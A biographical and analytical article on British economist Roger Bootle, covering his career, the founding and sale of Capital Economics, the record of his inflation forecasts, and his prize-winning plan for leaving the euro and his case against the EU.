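# Roger Bootle: economist, founder of Capital Economics and author of The AI Economy

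## From Oxford lecturer to founder of Capital Economics

Roger Bootle (born 1952) is a British economist and the founder of Capital Economics, a London consultancy that sells macroeconomic forecasts and analysis to banks, funds and companies. Before that he was group chief economist of HSBC. He writes a column for The Daily Telegraph and has published several books for general readers, of which *The Death of Inflation* (1996) sold best. People who follow the economics of artificial intelligence mostly know him for *The AI Economy* (2019), on what robots and AI may do to work, wages and welfare. He published it in his mid-sixties, after a career spent on money, inflation and interest rates.

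Most online biographies of Bootle come from one text, Capital Economics' *Roger Bootle*. Whole sentences from it also appear in the *Roger Bootle* pages of Policy Exchange, a think tank, and Gordon Poole, a speaker agency, so when these pages agree on a date, they count as only one source. Some details can be checked against company filings, parliamentary papers and press reports on the two sales of shares in his firm.

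### Oxford and the banks

Bootle took two degrees at Oxford, studying philosophy, politics and economics at Merton College and then doing graduate work at Nuffield College. His first job, according to Advertising Week's *Roger Bootle*, was as an economics lecturer at St Anne's College, Oxford. He then moved to the City, London's financial district, as an economist for the stockbroker Capel-Cure Myers and for Lloyds Merchant Bank. In 1989 he joined Midland Bank, then one of Britain's big high-street banks. HSBC bought Midland in 1992, and Bootle was the group's chief economist by the time he left in 1998.

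A bank's profits from multi-year loans, government bonds and currency trading depend on future interest rates, inflation and exchange rates. Its chief economist runs the team that forecasts them. Some of the forecasts help the bank's managers decide how much to lend and at what rate. The bank sends the rest to clients, usually free of charge, hoping they will trade with it. Bootle came to think that using forecasts to attract trading corrupted the forecasts, and this complaint led him to found Capital Economics.

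He wrote two technical books before any of the popular ones. *Theory of Money* (1978), with W. T. Newlyn, belongs to monetary economics, the study of what money is, how banks create it and how its quantity bears on prices. *Index-Linked Gilts* (1985) is a practical guide for investors. A gilt is a bond of the British government. An ordinary gilt pays a fixed number of pounds, so inflation eats into its value. The government ties the payments on an index-linked gilt to the retail prices index. Take £100 of such a bond with interest of 2% a year. If prices have risen by half since the issue date, the yearly interest has grown from £2 to £3, and if the bond falls due at that point the holder gets back £150. (In practice the calculation uses an index figure some months old, so the protection is slightly imperfect.)

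Anyone choosing between the two kinds of gilt is making a bet on inflation, and the terms of the bet are easy to work out:

breakeven inflation = (1 + yield on the ordinary gilt) ÷ (1 + yield on the index-linked gilt above inflation) − 1

If ordinary gilts yield 10% and index-linked gilts yield 3.5% on top of inflation, the breakeven inflation rate is 1.10 ÷ 1.035 − 1, or about 6.3% a year. If inflation averages less than that until the bonds mature, the buyer of the ordinary gilt does better. An adviser on index-linked gilts therefore needs a view on future inflation, the subject on which Bootle later made his name.

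### The Wise Men and the Treasury Committee

Kenneth Clarke, Chancellor of the Exchequer from 1993 to 1997, appointed Bootle to the panel of independent economists that the press called the "Wise Men". Clarke's predecessor, Norman Lamont, had set up the panel at the end of 1992, a few months after Britain was forced out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept European currencies within set bands against one another. The exit had badly damaged the Treasury's reputation as a forecaster. Panel members gave the Chancellor their own forecasts and advice, which he was free to ignore.

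Bootle then served for longer as a specialist adviser to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs who question the Chancellor, the Treasury and the Bank of England. According to UK Parliament, the House's rules let a committee appoint such advisers to "supply information which is not readily available" or to "elucidate matters of complexity". Advisers brief the MPs, who ask the questions and sign the reports. The Treasury and the Bank make the policy, and the committee examines what they have done, so *Roger Bootle*, from the speaker agency Speakers Associates, is generous in counting the role as part of nearly two decades "inside UK economic policymaking".

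Capital Economics and Policy Exchange say he started in 1998 and Gordon Poole says 1997, but all three say he left in 2017. The 1998 date is more likely to be right, since the other biographies were probably based on the firm's. The 2017 date fits the parliamentary record, as Bootle was appearing before the same committee as a witness by December 2018. *Response to the Treasury and Bank of England assessments* (Bootle, 2018) is his written evidence on the official estimates of what various forms of Brexit would cost. In it, he warned the MPs against "anything that smacks of a pretence to certainty".

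He has also been economic adviser to the accountancy firm Deloitte and a visiting professor at Manchester Business School, and he is an honorary fellow of the Institute of Actuaries.

Bootle kept one advisory post for some nineteen years, although chancellors and committees have plenty of economists to choose from, so he was presumably useful to the people he advised. His posts also let him watch closely how officials defend a forecast under questioning. But they are almost no evidence of whether his advice was right. The Wise Men came from rival schools of economics and often disagreed, so a seat on the panel did not show that a member was accurate. A specialist adviser briefs the MPs, who then publish conclusions in the committee's name, and an outsider cannot tell which of those conclusions began with Bootle.

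### A firm that charges for its forecasts

Bootle started Capital Economics in 1999, the year after he left HSBC, and soon brought over two colleagues from the bank. The firm gives 1999 as its founding date, but the legal company is older. Endole's company data page, *Capital Economics Limited*, gives its incorporation date as March 1990, and the official register, Companies House's *Capital Economics Limited*, lists Bootle as a director from before March 1992, when he was still at Midland.

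Bootle explained the idea behind Capital Economics in a 2016 City A.M. interview, *Roger Bootle of Capital Economics talks Brexit, macroeconomics and making a market*. Big investment banks dominated economic research and gave it away, and he saw two problems with this. First, a bank may profit when clients act on its predictions, so it has a reason to predict whatever gets them to trade. He recalled that during the dotcom boom of the late 1990s it was very hard to find a Wall Street analyst who was gloomy about technology shares. Second, because nobody paid for the research, nobody had much incentive to get it right. He found it odd that economists who preached the efficiency of markets worked in a field that had no market of its own.

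Clients pay to subscribe to Capital Economics' research services, each of which covers a region, a country or a subject such as commodities or property. The firm also sells data, events and custom consultancy. In 2018 it had 27 services and about 1,500 client institutions, most of them in finance. It has no banking or trading arm, and it concludes in *Who We Are* that "the only thing we are paid to do is be right".

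That goes too far, because although subscriptions remove the conflict of interest that Bootle objected to, they create another pressure. An investor who can read the average forecast for free will pay only for something different, and the same page carries the slogan "Challenging Consensus". This gives the firm a commercial reason to prefer unusual forecasts to dull ones, though one would have to check its forecasting record to see whether it does.

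Shortly before the first sale of shares, Capital Economics employed 50 people in London, Toronto and Singapore. According to Professional Adviser's *Roger Bootle eyes Capital Economics sale*, it made a pre-tax profit of £4.9 million on revenue of £13.3 million, a margin of more than a third. Bootle owned two thirds of the shares.

In October 2014 he and his fellow shareholders sold a minority stake to LDC, the private equity arm of Lloyds Banking Group, in a deal that valued the firm at £70 million. King (2014), in *LDC backs Capital Economics*, counted 1,300 clients in 70 countries and put the foreign share of revenue at 70%, with the United States the largest market. LDC's own outlay was under £25 million. (Bootle's City A.M. interview has the deal in November, but the register for a sister company, Companies House's *Capital Economics Research Limited*, shows LDC's two directors joining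 the board on 24 October.)

Bootle told City A.M. that the firm needed managers rather than money: "I'm a bit of an entrepreneur, but we are not natural managers." LDC says the other purposes were to spread the shares more widely among the staff and to plan for the succession. Bootle soon stepped back, becoming a part-time, non-executive chairman in the autumn of 2016. Bob Dowson, who had joined a year earlier as commercial director, took over as chief executive. The firm said Bootle wanted more time for journalism, speaking and books, according to Investment Week's *Capital Economics founder Bootle steps down to non exec role*. *The AI Economy* appeared three years later.

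Bootle had wanted the existing owners to keep a majority of the shares. He said in the 2016 interview that a firm with an outside majority owner could still be independent, "a bit like the BBC", but that people might stop seeing it that way. Less than two years later, in March 2018, he sold control to another private equity firm, Phoenix Equity Partners, in a deal that valued the company at about £95 million. By then it had revenue of more than £22.5 million and more than 140 staff. LDC left with two and a half times its money, then bought back in as a minority investor a month later.

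Reports of the 2018 sale differ on Bootle's role afterwards. City A.M.'s *Roger Bootle's research firm Capital Economics set for £95m sale*, relying on Sky News, said he was about to become non-executive chairman, a position he had already held for more than a year. Capital Economics announced that he would continue as part-time chairman and keep a significant stake. That stake must now be far below the two thirds he once held. British companies have to register anyone who holds more than a quarter of their shares or votes, and Verif-AI's *CE Topco Limited*, which draws on the 2026 register, lists only Phoenix for the parent company. It puts Phoenix's holding at between 25% and 50% of the shares, so although press accounts describe a majority stake, Phoenix's control may rest on something else, such as extra voting rights.

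Growth has slowed since the sale. Endole's *Ce Topco Limited* puts the group's turnover for 2024 at £24.0 million, 5% down on the year before, with 136 employees. That is only about 7% above the 2018 figure, while British prices rose by more than a fifth, so the firm has shrunk in real terms. The parent company also owes some £133 million more than it owns. This may not be a sign of trouble, because private equity owners often put their money in as loans, on which unpaid interest builds up, and the main operating company had net assets of £37 million. The firm claimed more than 60 economists in 2018, more than 70 in 2024 and more than 60 again in 2026.

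### His position now

Bootle has not been chairman of Capital Economics since July 2024 at the latest, when Capital Economics (2024) announced Heath Davies, who came from the software industry, as chairman of the board. Some reference works still give Bootle the title. He used it in his evidence to Parliament in December 2018, but even then his position was unclear, because Companies House's *CE Topco Limited* lists another director of the parent company, Philip Lenon, with the occupation "Chairman" from March 2018 to April 2023. Perhaps Lenon chaired the parent while Bootle still chaired the operating firm.

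Capital Economics now describes Bootle as senior independent adviser and non-executive director, which means he sits on the board but does not run the business day to day. The company does not list him in its leadership team. Neil Shearing, group chief economist since 2018, directs the research.

The firm's forecasts therefore do not necessarily reflect Bootle's views, and did not even when he was more closely involved. He campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum but let his economists reach their own view. He told City A.M. that a straw poll in the office produced "a decided majority for Remain". He now publishes much of his work outside the firm, in his newspaper column and in papers for Policy Exchange on British taxation, housing, road pricing and the health service.

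## Forecasts in his books and newspaper column

In *The Death of Inflation* (1996), Bootle told general readers that the continual rise in prices they had known all their lives was coming to an end. He finished the manuscript in January 1996, according to The Motley Fool's *Fool Face Rogue Missives*, and the hardback came out in July. (Some lists date the book to 1998, but they give the ISBN of the 1996 hardback. One extract contains figures up to February 1997, so Bootle evidently updated the text for a later printing.)

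### Why he expected inflation to die

Bootle summarised the argument in "The Death of Inflation", a 1997 article in *World Economic Affairs*. He began with a price series for England that runs back to the thirteenth century. Prices jumped in wartime and usually fell afterwards. When Britain finally left the gold standard in 1931, they were only about 30% higher than in 1711. Prices began to rise year after year in peacetime only after the Second World War.

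Bootle thought the usual explanation for inflation, that governments gave up gold and could then print as much money as they liked, missed the reason they gave it up. Under the gold standard, prices and wages sometimes had to fall. By the 1920s they no longer fell easily, so a drop in demand cut output and jobs instead. After the Second World War, governments put full employment first, but the same rigidity wrecked that policy too. Wages and prices rose after every shock but hardly slowed in a slump, so the oil shocks of the 1970s pushed inflation up to intolerable levels.

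Bootle attributed inflation to the power of producers: strong unions, a few entrenched firms in each industry, and large state-owned companies. He thought several forces were breaking that power. New technology was cutting costs, low-wage countries in Asia and elsewhere were undercutting western firms, governments were privatising, unions were losing members and influence, and shoppers had become fussier about price. He therefore expected few upward shocks from costs and "a continuing supply of shocks which reduce the price level", and he thought any upward shocks that did come would be easier to contain. He expected these forces to last for decades, but acknowledged that a government could still cause inflation by mismanaging its budget or its money.

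His best evidence was that American unemployment had recently fallen to just over 5% without the rise in inflation that many forecasters expected, and that inflation had risen only modestly in several European countries that had devalued in 1992 and 1993.

In an extract from the book, *The Zero Era*, Bootle wrote that the West was returning to a world in which shop prices would fall in some years and rise in others. Pay would rise by 2% or 3% in good years and stand still or fall in bad ones. House prices would be as likely to fall as to rise, and interest rates would move between 2% and 4%.

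This affects households through compounding. After ten years of 2% inflation, goods that cost £100 today cost about £122 (100 × 1.02¹⁰). At 8%, roughly the British average in the 1980s, they cost about £216 (100 × 1.08¹⁰). A house buyer who earns £20,000 and borrows £60,000 owes three years' pay. If pay just keeps up with prices and the buyer repays nothing, the debt falls to about 1.4 years' pay after ten years at 8%, but only to 2.5 at 2%. Borrowers could no longer count on inflation to pay off much of the mortgage, or on a rising house price to get them out of difficulty. Savers would get lower interest but lose little by it, since 4% interest with 2% inflation adds about as much to their buying power as 10% with 8%.

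Bootle also warned in the book about deflation, a general fall in prices. Japan had cut its interest rate to 0.5% by the end of 1995 and had almost no room to cut further. He thought western governments in the same position would probably hesitate to borrow and spend their way out because they already owed so much. Later events in Britain supported his view. The Bank of England cut its rate to 0.5% in March 2009, and from 2010 the government cut spending in a weak economy, citing its debts.

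### How the forecast turned out

Reviewers liked *The Death of Inflation* but were less convinced by the claim in its title. Publishers Weekly's 1996 review found that Bootle overstated his case. Simpson, then economic adviser to the insurer Standard Life, reviewed the book in *Heralding the dawn of the zero inflation era*. He thought a revival of inflation within five years quite unlikely, but objected that Bootle had no theory of what causes inflation and so could not show that it was finished. He advised readers "don't bet your pension on" the promised era of zero inflation.

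Bootle was broadly right about inflation for a quarter of a century. British consumer prices rose by an average of 2% a year in the 25 years after the Bank of England gained its independence in 1997, according to the Economics Observatory, compared with 12.6% in the 1970s and 7.5% in the 1980s. He had argued that bond markets were too afraid of inflation. Ten-year gilt yields fell from nearly 8% in 1996 to less than 5% by the end of 1998, so investors who believed him and bought early made large gains.

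But 2% is not zero, and over 25 years it raises prices by about 64%. His more detailed forecasts had mixed results:

| Forecast for the "zero era" | What happened in Britain, 1997 to 2021 |
|---|---|
| Prices fall in some years | Consumer prices rose every year except 2015, when they were flat |
| Pay rises of 2–3% in good years, none in bad ones | About 4% a year before 2008, about 2% in the decade after |
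| House prices as likely to fall as to rise | Roughly tripled by 2007, fell for about eighteen months, then rose in most years |
| Interest rates of 2–4% | Bank of England rate mostly above 4% until late 2008, then below 1% from March 2009 |

Bootle's costly mistake was his forecast for house prices. Low inflation brought lower interest rates, which let buyers borrow more and bid prices up. Anyone who put off buying a home because of the book then faced much higher prices.

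It is also unclear whether inflation stayed low for Bootle's reasons. Ragan (1997), in *The Death of Inflation*, introduced a debate between Bootle and John Crow, a former governor of the Bank of Canada, who argued that future inflation depended crucially on central banks. Mark Carney took a similar view as governor of the Bank of England, crediting Britain's success to the inflation target it adopted in 1992 in *A Framework for All Seasons?* (Carney, 2020). Bootle thought central banks deserved only part of the credit. This cannot be settled from the figures, because cheap imports, weaker unions and inflation targets all arrived in Britain at around the same time.

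### The return of inflation

In January 2021, with British inflation below 1%, Bootle warned that it might soon pick up. The blog Ad Orientem (2021) summarised his reasons: households had saved unusually large sums during the pandemic and wanted to spend them, while governments and central banks were still pumping money into the economy.

He went further that June in a Bloomberg interview, *Economist Who Said Inflation Was Dead Now Thinks It's Alive*. He called the shift "a sea change" and said the forces behind his 1996 book's argument were fading. He thought the drive to cut carbon emissions to net zero would be the biggest source of rising costs. He wanted central banks to start raising interest rates early, in small steps. He expected British inflation to reach 3% or slightly more. He thought it might climb further if rates stayed where they were, but he didn't expect double figures.

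Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the highest rate since 1981 according to estimates by the ONS, Britain's statistics office. Bootle had predicted the rise early but was badly wrong about its size. In his defence, Russia invaded Ukraine eight months after the interview. Wren-Lewis (2026), in *Pre-emptive monetary policy*, attributes the surge to the jump in energy and food prices after the invasion and, in part, to an overheated labour market. Net zero was not the main cause, but Bootle had foreseen the strong demand.

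In a later Telegraph column, quoted in Think Beyond the Obvious' *Könnte die neue Ära der Inflation höhere Zinsen bringen als gedacht?*, Bootle discussed a paper he called "fascinating", by Graeme Wheeler, a former governor of New Zealand's central bank, and Bryce Wilkinson. They blamed the surge in inflation mainly on central banks that had kept interest rates far too low. In 1997 Bootle had complained that such explanations put central banks "too much in the driving-seat".

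The surge counts against the book's claim that cost shocks would be few. It fits better with the claim that they would be easier to contain, because inflation fell without a large rise in unemployment, though many economists had said in 2023 that only a severe slowdown would reduce it. But Wren-Lewis credits this to public trust that central banks would hit their targets, which is closer to Crow's view than to Bootle's. Private-sector pay was also still growing by about 6% a year until early 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that relies on weak unions.

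Bootle's claim that energy price shocks are now easier to contain is facing a second test. Inflation rose from 2.6% in June 2026 to 3.6% in October, as the war with Iran pushed up energy prices. Motor fuel cost a third more than a year earlier, according to the ONS. On 5 November the Bank of England raised its rate to 4%, its first increase in more than three years, according to The Spectator's *Economics newsletter*. *A Nobel for the Economy We Used to Have* (Kharchenko, 2026) reports that the Bank expects inflation of about 5% by the middle of 2027. So far the rise has not spread to pay, which is growing at just over 3% in the private sector. If pay starts to rise faster too, Bootle's claim will look weaker.

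### The firm's list of successes

Capital Economics lists seven successful forecasts in its biography of Bootle. The company says he predicted lasting low inflation in October 1990, when British inflation was close to 11%. That would be a more impressive forecast than the one in his 1996 book, because inflation had already fallen below 3% by then.

The firm does not give the date or wording of the other six forecasts, and for most of them the date matters a great deal. The only one with a number is that interest rates would rise to 15% in 1989, which they did that October. Rates had been 7.5% in May 1988 and 14% in May 1989, so Bootle's forecast would have been remarkable in the spring of 1988 but fairly ordinary by the summer of 1989.

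The firm also says he foresaw Britain's exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992 and the fall in inflation and interest rates that followed. The second forecast is the better one because, by Bootle's account in World Economic Affairs, markets and professional economists had all expected devaluation to raise inflation. Instead, inflation fell, and the British interest rate dropped from 10% to 6% by January 1993. However, his account dates from several years later and does not include what he himself had said beforehand.

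Between 1979 and 1981, Bootle is supposed to have realised that inflation would fall sharply even though the money supply was growing fast. Inflation fell from about 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983. That view fits his later writing, in which he argued that the money supply may grow simply because people want to keep more of their wealth in the bank.

The dotcom crash shows that a forecast can be right about direction but wrong by years about timing. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was at about 1,300. The index passed 5,000 in March 2000 before falling to about 1,100 in October 2002. A client who sold shares in 1997 because a forecaster predicted the crash would have missed a near-quadrupling in their price before it came.

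*Money for Nothing* (2003) contrasts real wealth, which comes from producing more, with the paper wealth of rising asset prices. Capital Economics says the book "correctly anticipated the financial crisis". But British house prices rose for four more years, and even at the bottom of the slump in 2009 they were higher than when the book came out. The fall in property prices became a world crisis because banks stopped lending to one another, and warning that houses are too expensive is not the same as forecasting that. In its list, the firm makes a more modest claim, crediting Bootle with seeing a property bubble and with "foreseeing the serious impact of the credit crunch", which he could have done after the crunch had begun.

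He returned to the subject in *The Trouble with Markets* (2009), his account of the deep causes of the 2008 crisis and the threat it posed to capitalism. The book is analysis rather than a forecast, since the crash had already happened.

### The column, and what a full count would need

Most of Bootle's published forecasts are probably in his Daily Telegraph column, which usually appears weekly. He was already writing it in 2012, when the Comment Awards named him economics commentator of the year, and Capital Economics still describes him as a regular columnist for the paper. The award recognises commentary, so it isn't evidence that his forecasts were accurate. He writes mainly about inflation, interest rates, the public finances and Europe, and more recently about AI.

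The firm gives the number of Bootle's correct forecasts but not the total he made, so his success rate can't be calculated. Seven correct forecasts would be an excellent record out of ten but a poor one out of seventy. If only one column in five contained a checkable forecast, he would pass seventy in about seven years. The firm also had good reason to leave out his failures, such as his forecast that the euro would break up.

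Calculating his accuracy rate would require collecting every forecast he published in a fixed period, with its date and exact wording, and deciding what counts as correct before looking at the results. "Inflation will rise" is much easier to get right than "inflation will reach 3%". In June 2021 Bootle would have been right on the first and, depending on the rule, wrong on the second.

His results would then need to be compared with other people's. The economist Wynne Godley made this point about Tim Congdon, a City forecaster who had sat with him on the first panel of Wise Men and had republished years of his old newspaper articles. In *Letting things rip*, published in the London Review of Books, Godley argued that a writer who appeals to past successes must show that opponents did not forecast equally well, and that he was right "for the right reasons". This matters for forecasts of low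 inflation, because anyone who had forecast 2% every January from 1997 to 2020 would have come close in most years without any theory.

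## The prize-winning plan for leaving the euro, and his case against the EU

In July 2012 Bootle and six colleagues at Capital Economics won the £250,000 Wolfson Economics Prize, his biggest, for a guide to leaving the euro. Greece was in the fifth year of a deep recession, its government had just defaulted on part of its debt, and many investors thought it would be the first country to leave. Bootle also expected a departure, but no country has left.

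Simon Wolfson, a Conservative peer and chief executive of the clothing chain Next, launched the prize. The Charles Wolfson Charitable Trust funded it, and Policy Exchange ran it. Entrants had to explain how best to manage member states' departure from the euro so that all current members could prosper afterwards. The question began with "if", so entrants didn't have to show that a country would or should leave. There were 425 entries, according to Washington Examiner's *London team wins prize for study of euro exit* (2012), including one from an eleven-year-old Dutch boy who wanted Greece to divide its euros among its creditors like slices of pizza.

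The judges found no winner at first and gave the five finalists until the end of May to revise their essays. They then unanimously judged the Capital Economics entry the "most credible solution", according to MercoPress' *“Leaving the Euro; a practical guide” wins the 2012 Wolfson Economics Prize* (2012). Bootle was the lead author. In City AM's *Bootle’s team wins £250,000 for Grexit plan*, he called the scheme "detailed and thorough, but not novel". His description is fair, since much of the essay applies lessons from earlier devaluations and defaults in Argentina, Russia and South-East Asia.

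### Why he thought weak members should leave

*Leaving the euro* (Bootle, 2012) started from an old problem with fixed exchange rates. Since the euro began in 1999, costs had risen much faster in Greece, Portugal, Spain, Italy and Ireland than in Germany, opening a gap that Bootle put at 30–40%. These countries could not sell enough abroad, and several had also run up more debt than they could repay. Without their own currencies to devalue, they had to bring wages and prices down instead, and governments were attempting this through austerity (higher taxes and lower public spending).

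As under the gold standard, money wages rarely fall until unemployment is very high. Lower pay also makes debts harder to repay. A worker whose pay drops from €2,000 to €1,400 a month still owes the same mortgage.

After a devaluation, the same worker would still earn 2,000 a month in the new currency, but foreigners could buy what the worker made for less. Imports would cost more, so the worker would be poorer. But everyone would take the loss at about the same time, and the country would not need years of mass unemployment to force wages down. This works only if pay then lags behind prices. If wages rose enough to offset the fall in the currency, the country would be no more competitive than before.

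Latvia had kept its exchange rate fixed and cut pay instead. Its output fell by about 24% and unemployment rose to just over 20%. Bootle also thought economic reform would be far too slow. He wrote that a government which raised productivity growth by half a percentage point a year would have worked a miracle, and that even at that rate, closing a 30% gap would take more than fifty years.

Bootle considered some cleverer schemes and rejected them. A country could leave the euro and rejoin within days at a lower exchange rate, but investors would then expect it to do the same again. A government could instead cut every wage, price, deposit and debt by law on the same day, but no country had tried this, and he expected people to feel cheated out of their money.

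### How the plan would work

Bootle used Greece as his example and called the new currency the drachma. The prime minister, the finance minister, the central bank governor and a few officials would spend no more than a month planning the exit in secret. On a Friday they would tell the rest of the eurozone and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the public shortly afterwards. They would close the banks and cash machines at once and block electronic transfers.

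The case for secrecy follows from Bootle's estimate that the drachma would fall by 55%. Someone who withdrew €10,000 from a Greek bank on the Friday morning could later exchange it for about 22,200 drachmas (10,000 ÷ 0.45), but would have only 10,000 drachmas if they had left it there. Anybody who heard of the plan in time would therefore rush to withdraw their money.

At one minute past midnight on the Monday, every wage, price, bank deposit and domestic bank loan would change from euros to drachmas at a rate of one to one. Shops would not need new price lists and would have one less excuse for rounding up. The government would order notes and coins only after the announcement, because they typically take about six months to produce and the plan would probably leak in that time. Until they arrived, people would pay mostly by card or bank transfer and use their old euro notes for small purchases.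 Shops could charge less to customers who paid in euros.

The drachma would then fall on the currency markets. Bootle made estimates for all five weak countries:

| Country | Fall needed in costs relative to other countries | Estimated fall in the new currency | Expected rise in prices | Value in euros of a €10,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 40% | 55% | 13% | €4,500 |
| Portugal | 40% | 55% | 15% | €4,500 |
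| Spain and Italy | 30% | 40% | 10% | €6,000 |
| Ireland | 15% | 25% | 10% | €7,500 |

A deposit of €10,000 in a Greek bank would become 10,000 drachmas, worth €4,500 after the drachma's fall. The saver would lose much less buying power at home, because many of the things Greeks buy come from Greece. If prices rose by 13%, the deposit would buy about as much there as €8,850 had before. Bootle expected inflation-adjusted wages to fall by between 5% and 20% in the first couple of years. He also warned that a new currency might drop by 70% or more at first, which would cut the deposit's value to €3,000 or less if spent abroad.

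Devaluation would make debts in euros impossible to pay. If a government owed 120% of GDP in euros, a 55% fall in its new currency would raise the debt to about 267% of GDP (120 ÷ 0.45). Bootle therefore wanted the Greek government to convert its bonds into drachmas, stop paying interest and negotiate the debt down to about 60% of GDP. Tully (2012), in *It's time to break up the Euro*, put the loss to most bondholders at 70%. Bootle replied to such figures that Greece would have to default even if it kept the euro, and that the default would probably be larger if it stayed.

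Greek banks owned many of these bonds, so a default could ruin them. Under the plan, the central bank would lend them as many drachmas as they needed and the government would provide new capital. Bootle thought this might cost the equivalent of €80 billion, about 37% of Greek GDP. To keep inflation from wiping out the benefit of the devaluation, the government would also adopt an inflation target and strict budget rules, and ban contracts that tie wages to prices.

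### The objections

While the finalists were revising their essays, the economist Richard Baldwin attacked the contest on VoxEU, the website he had founded, and compared it to a television talent show. He wrote that even the question was wrong, because every EU country, including Britain, belonged to the Economic and Monetary Union, and the sponsor must have meant the euro. He suspected that the organisers wanted publicity or, worse, a conservative assault on good economics. Yet he called Bootle's essay the only one worth reading in full. Bootle clarified in his final version that he took the question to be about leaving the euro.

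Baldwin's serious objection was that nobody could keep such a plan secret, because "Europe is no North Korea". He cited the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, who had warned in 2007 that people would move their money out as soon as a government began to discuss leaving, causing "the mother of all financial crises". Bootle accepted that the plan might leak. If it did, he wanted the government to restrict the movement of money immediately and leave sooner.

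This is the weakest part of the plan. A government that left early would not have finished preparing, and savers could start a bank run on suspicion alone, even without a leak. Bootle admitted that secrecy would also prevent the government from holding a referendum or seeking the opposition's agreement before it acted.

Baldwin also mocked the economics as decades out of date. He was probably referring to the Swan diagram, which the Australian economist Trevor Swan published in 1955. Swan showed that a country generally has to adjust both its domestic spending and its costs relative to other countries to achieve full employment without rising inflation and a sustainable balance of trade. A euro member cannot change its relative costs quickly, because it has no currency of its own to devalue. Bootle kept the diagram in an appendix and acknowledged its "serious theoretical defects", but his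 argument relies only on this basic point.

It was also unclear whether a country could legally leave the euro, because EU law described membership as irrevocable and provided no way out. Bootle replied that in a slump as bad as the Great Depression "economics must trump law". He relied on the principle that each state decides its own currency. This would let Greece convert debts governed by Greek law into drachmas, but debts under foreign law would probably stay in euros. Most Greek government bonds, however, had moved to English law in the debt restructuring earlier that year, so Greece could still default on them but could not convert them by decree. Bootle mentions this in the body of the essay but leaves it out of his final list of steps.

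The damage could also spread to other countries. Bootle estimated that if all five weak members left and defaulted, and other governments covered all of their own banks' direct losses, public debt would rise by 3.6% of GDP in Germany and 5.6% in France. He warned that the indirect losses might be much bigger. The Adam Smith Institute's rival paper, *An entry to the Wolfson competition*, was gloomier, putting losses spreading through the banks at €740 billion and the cost of the policy response at another €1 trillion.

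To protect Spain and Italy after a Greek exit, Bootle wanted the European Central Bank to support banks and buy government bonds, and the eurozone to at least quadruple its €500 billion rescue funds. Germany had opposed much smaller steps while Greece was still a member. He thought it might relent once chaos in Greece had shown other countries why they should stay. But if Greece did well, other countries might want to follow. In *Eurozone exit plan wins Wolfson Economics Prize*, Chu quoted him calling this "the biggest danger of contagion".

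### Why nobody used it

By 2010, Capital Economics put the chance of some form of euro break-up above 50%. In July 2012, Bootle called a break-up "likely" in City AM's *The Wolfson Prize winner sets out a plan for euro exit*. By September, according to Tully, he thought at least a partial break-up was inevitable.

No country has left the euro, and four have joined since 2012 (Latvia, Lithuania, Croatia and Bulgaria), bringing the total from 17 to 21 in 2026. Three weeks after Bootle won the prize, Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced that it would buy the bonds of troubled members that accepted its conditions. Their borrowing costs fell sharply, although the ECB never bought a bond under the programme. Bootle had recommended bond purchases to limit the damage after Greece left, but the ECB got much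 of the benefit by promising them while Greece was still a member.

Greece came closest to leaving in 2015, when a new government fell out with its creditors. Savers withdrew tens of billions of euros over several months. At the end of June the government closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Capital Economics updated its advice for clients as the talks faltered, and its paper *How would Greece leave the euro?* argued that most of the 2012 plan still applied. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but their government accepted a similar deal about a week later and kept the euro.

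These events tested parts of the plan. Greeks continued to pay by card while the banks were shut, as Bootle had expected. But savers had started withdrawing money long before any decision to leave, as Eichengreen had predicted. Bootle had also hoped to need controls for only a few days, but Greece kept some until 2019. In his defence, a Greek central bank with its own currency could have supplied the banks with as much money as they needed.

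His forecast was wrong, but the plan can still be good. A government is better off with a plan even if the chance of leaving is only one in ten, and with one the Greek government could have bargained in 2015 with a clearer idea of its alternative. Because the plan's value doesn't depend on the forecast, the prize is no evidence that Bootle was good at forecasting the euro's future. A forecaster who puts the chance of an event at just over 50% should expect to be wrong almost half the time. His use of "inevitable" is harder to defend, although he gave no date.

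He also made the more specific claim in his July 2012 article that the weak members could not return to solid growth and healthy public finances unless they left the euro. But Ireland, Spain and Portugal were growing well again within a few years, and Ireland and Portugal later ran budget surpluses. Greece fits his argument better. It lost about a quarter of its output, unemployment rose above 27%, and its economy is still smaller than in 2008. Bootle was right that staying would be very painful for Greece, but nobody can tell whether leaving would have been less painful.

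### His case against the EU

In *The Trouble with Europe* (2014), Bootle extended his criticism from the euro to the European Union as a whole. He revised the book after the Brexit referendum, publishing it in 2017 as *Making a Success of Brexit and Reforming the EU (Brexit edition)*. A new edition under the original title followed in June 2026.

He gave his main economic argument in a 2017 interview with the IEA, a free-market think tank. He thought the EU had slowed its members' growth for at least two decades, mostly through the euro but also through costly regulation, and would probably keep choosing bad policies. He also thought Britain probably couldn't have stayed in the EU for long without having to adopt the euro. This now looks doubtful, because Denmark and Sweden still use their own currencies, and Denmark has a legal right to stay out of the euro, as Britain had.

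In his 2018 evidence to MPs, Bootle pointed out that the British economy had grown by 44% since 1999, compared with 32% for France and Germany and 9% for Italy. This is good evidence against predictions of disaster if Britain kept the pound, but weaker evidence that the euro holds countries back, because Britain's population grew by about 13% and Germany's by only about 1%. Output per person therefore rose slightly more in Germany.

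Bootle belongs to Economists for Free Trade, a group of economists who supported Brexit, and he cited its forecast to the MPs. The group expected Brexit to add 7% to British GDP over 15 years, or a little under half a percent a year, through lower tariffs, deregulation, stronger competition, smaller payments to the EU and less unskilled migration. Patrick Minford of Cardiff University produced the figure with his own model, and said he could get similar results from the Treasury's model by changing its assumptions. If so, the results depended more on the assumptions than on the model. Bootle criticised the Treasury's forecasts for this, and the same criticism applies to the 7% forecast.

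His claims about the Treasury's record were better supported. Before the 2016 referendum, the Treasury forecast that a vote to leave would cause a year of falling output and raise unemployment by at least 520,000. By the time Bootle gave evidence in late 2018, the economy had grown by 3.2% since the vote and unemployment had fallen by 260,000.

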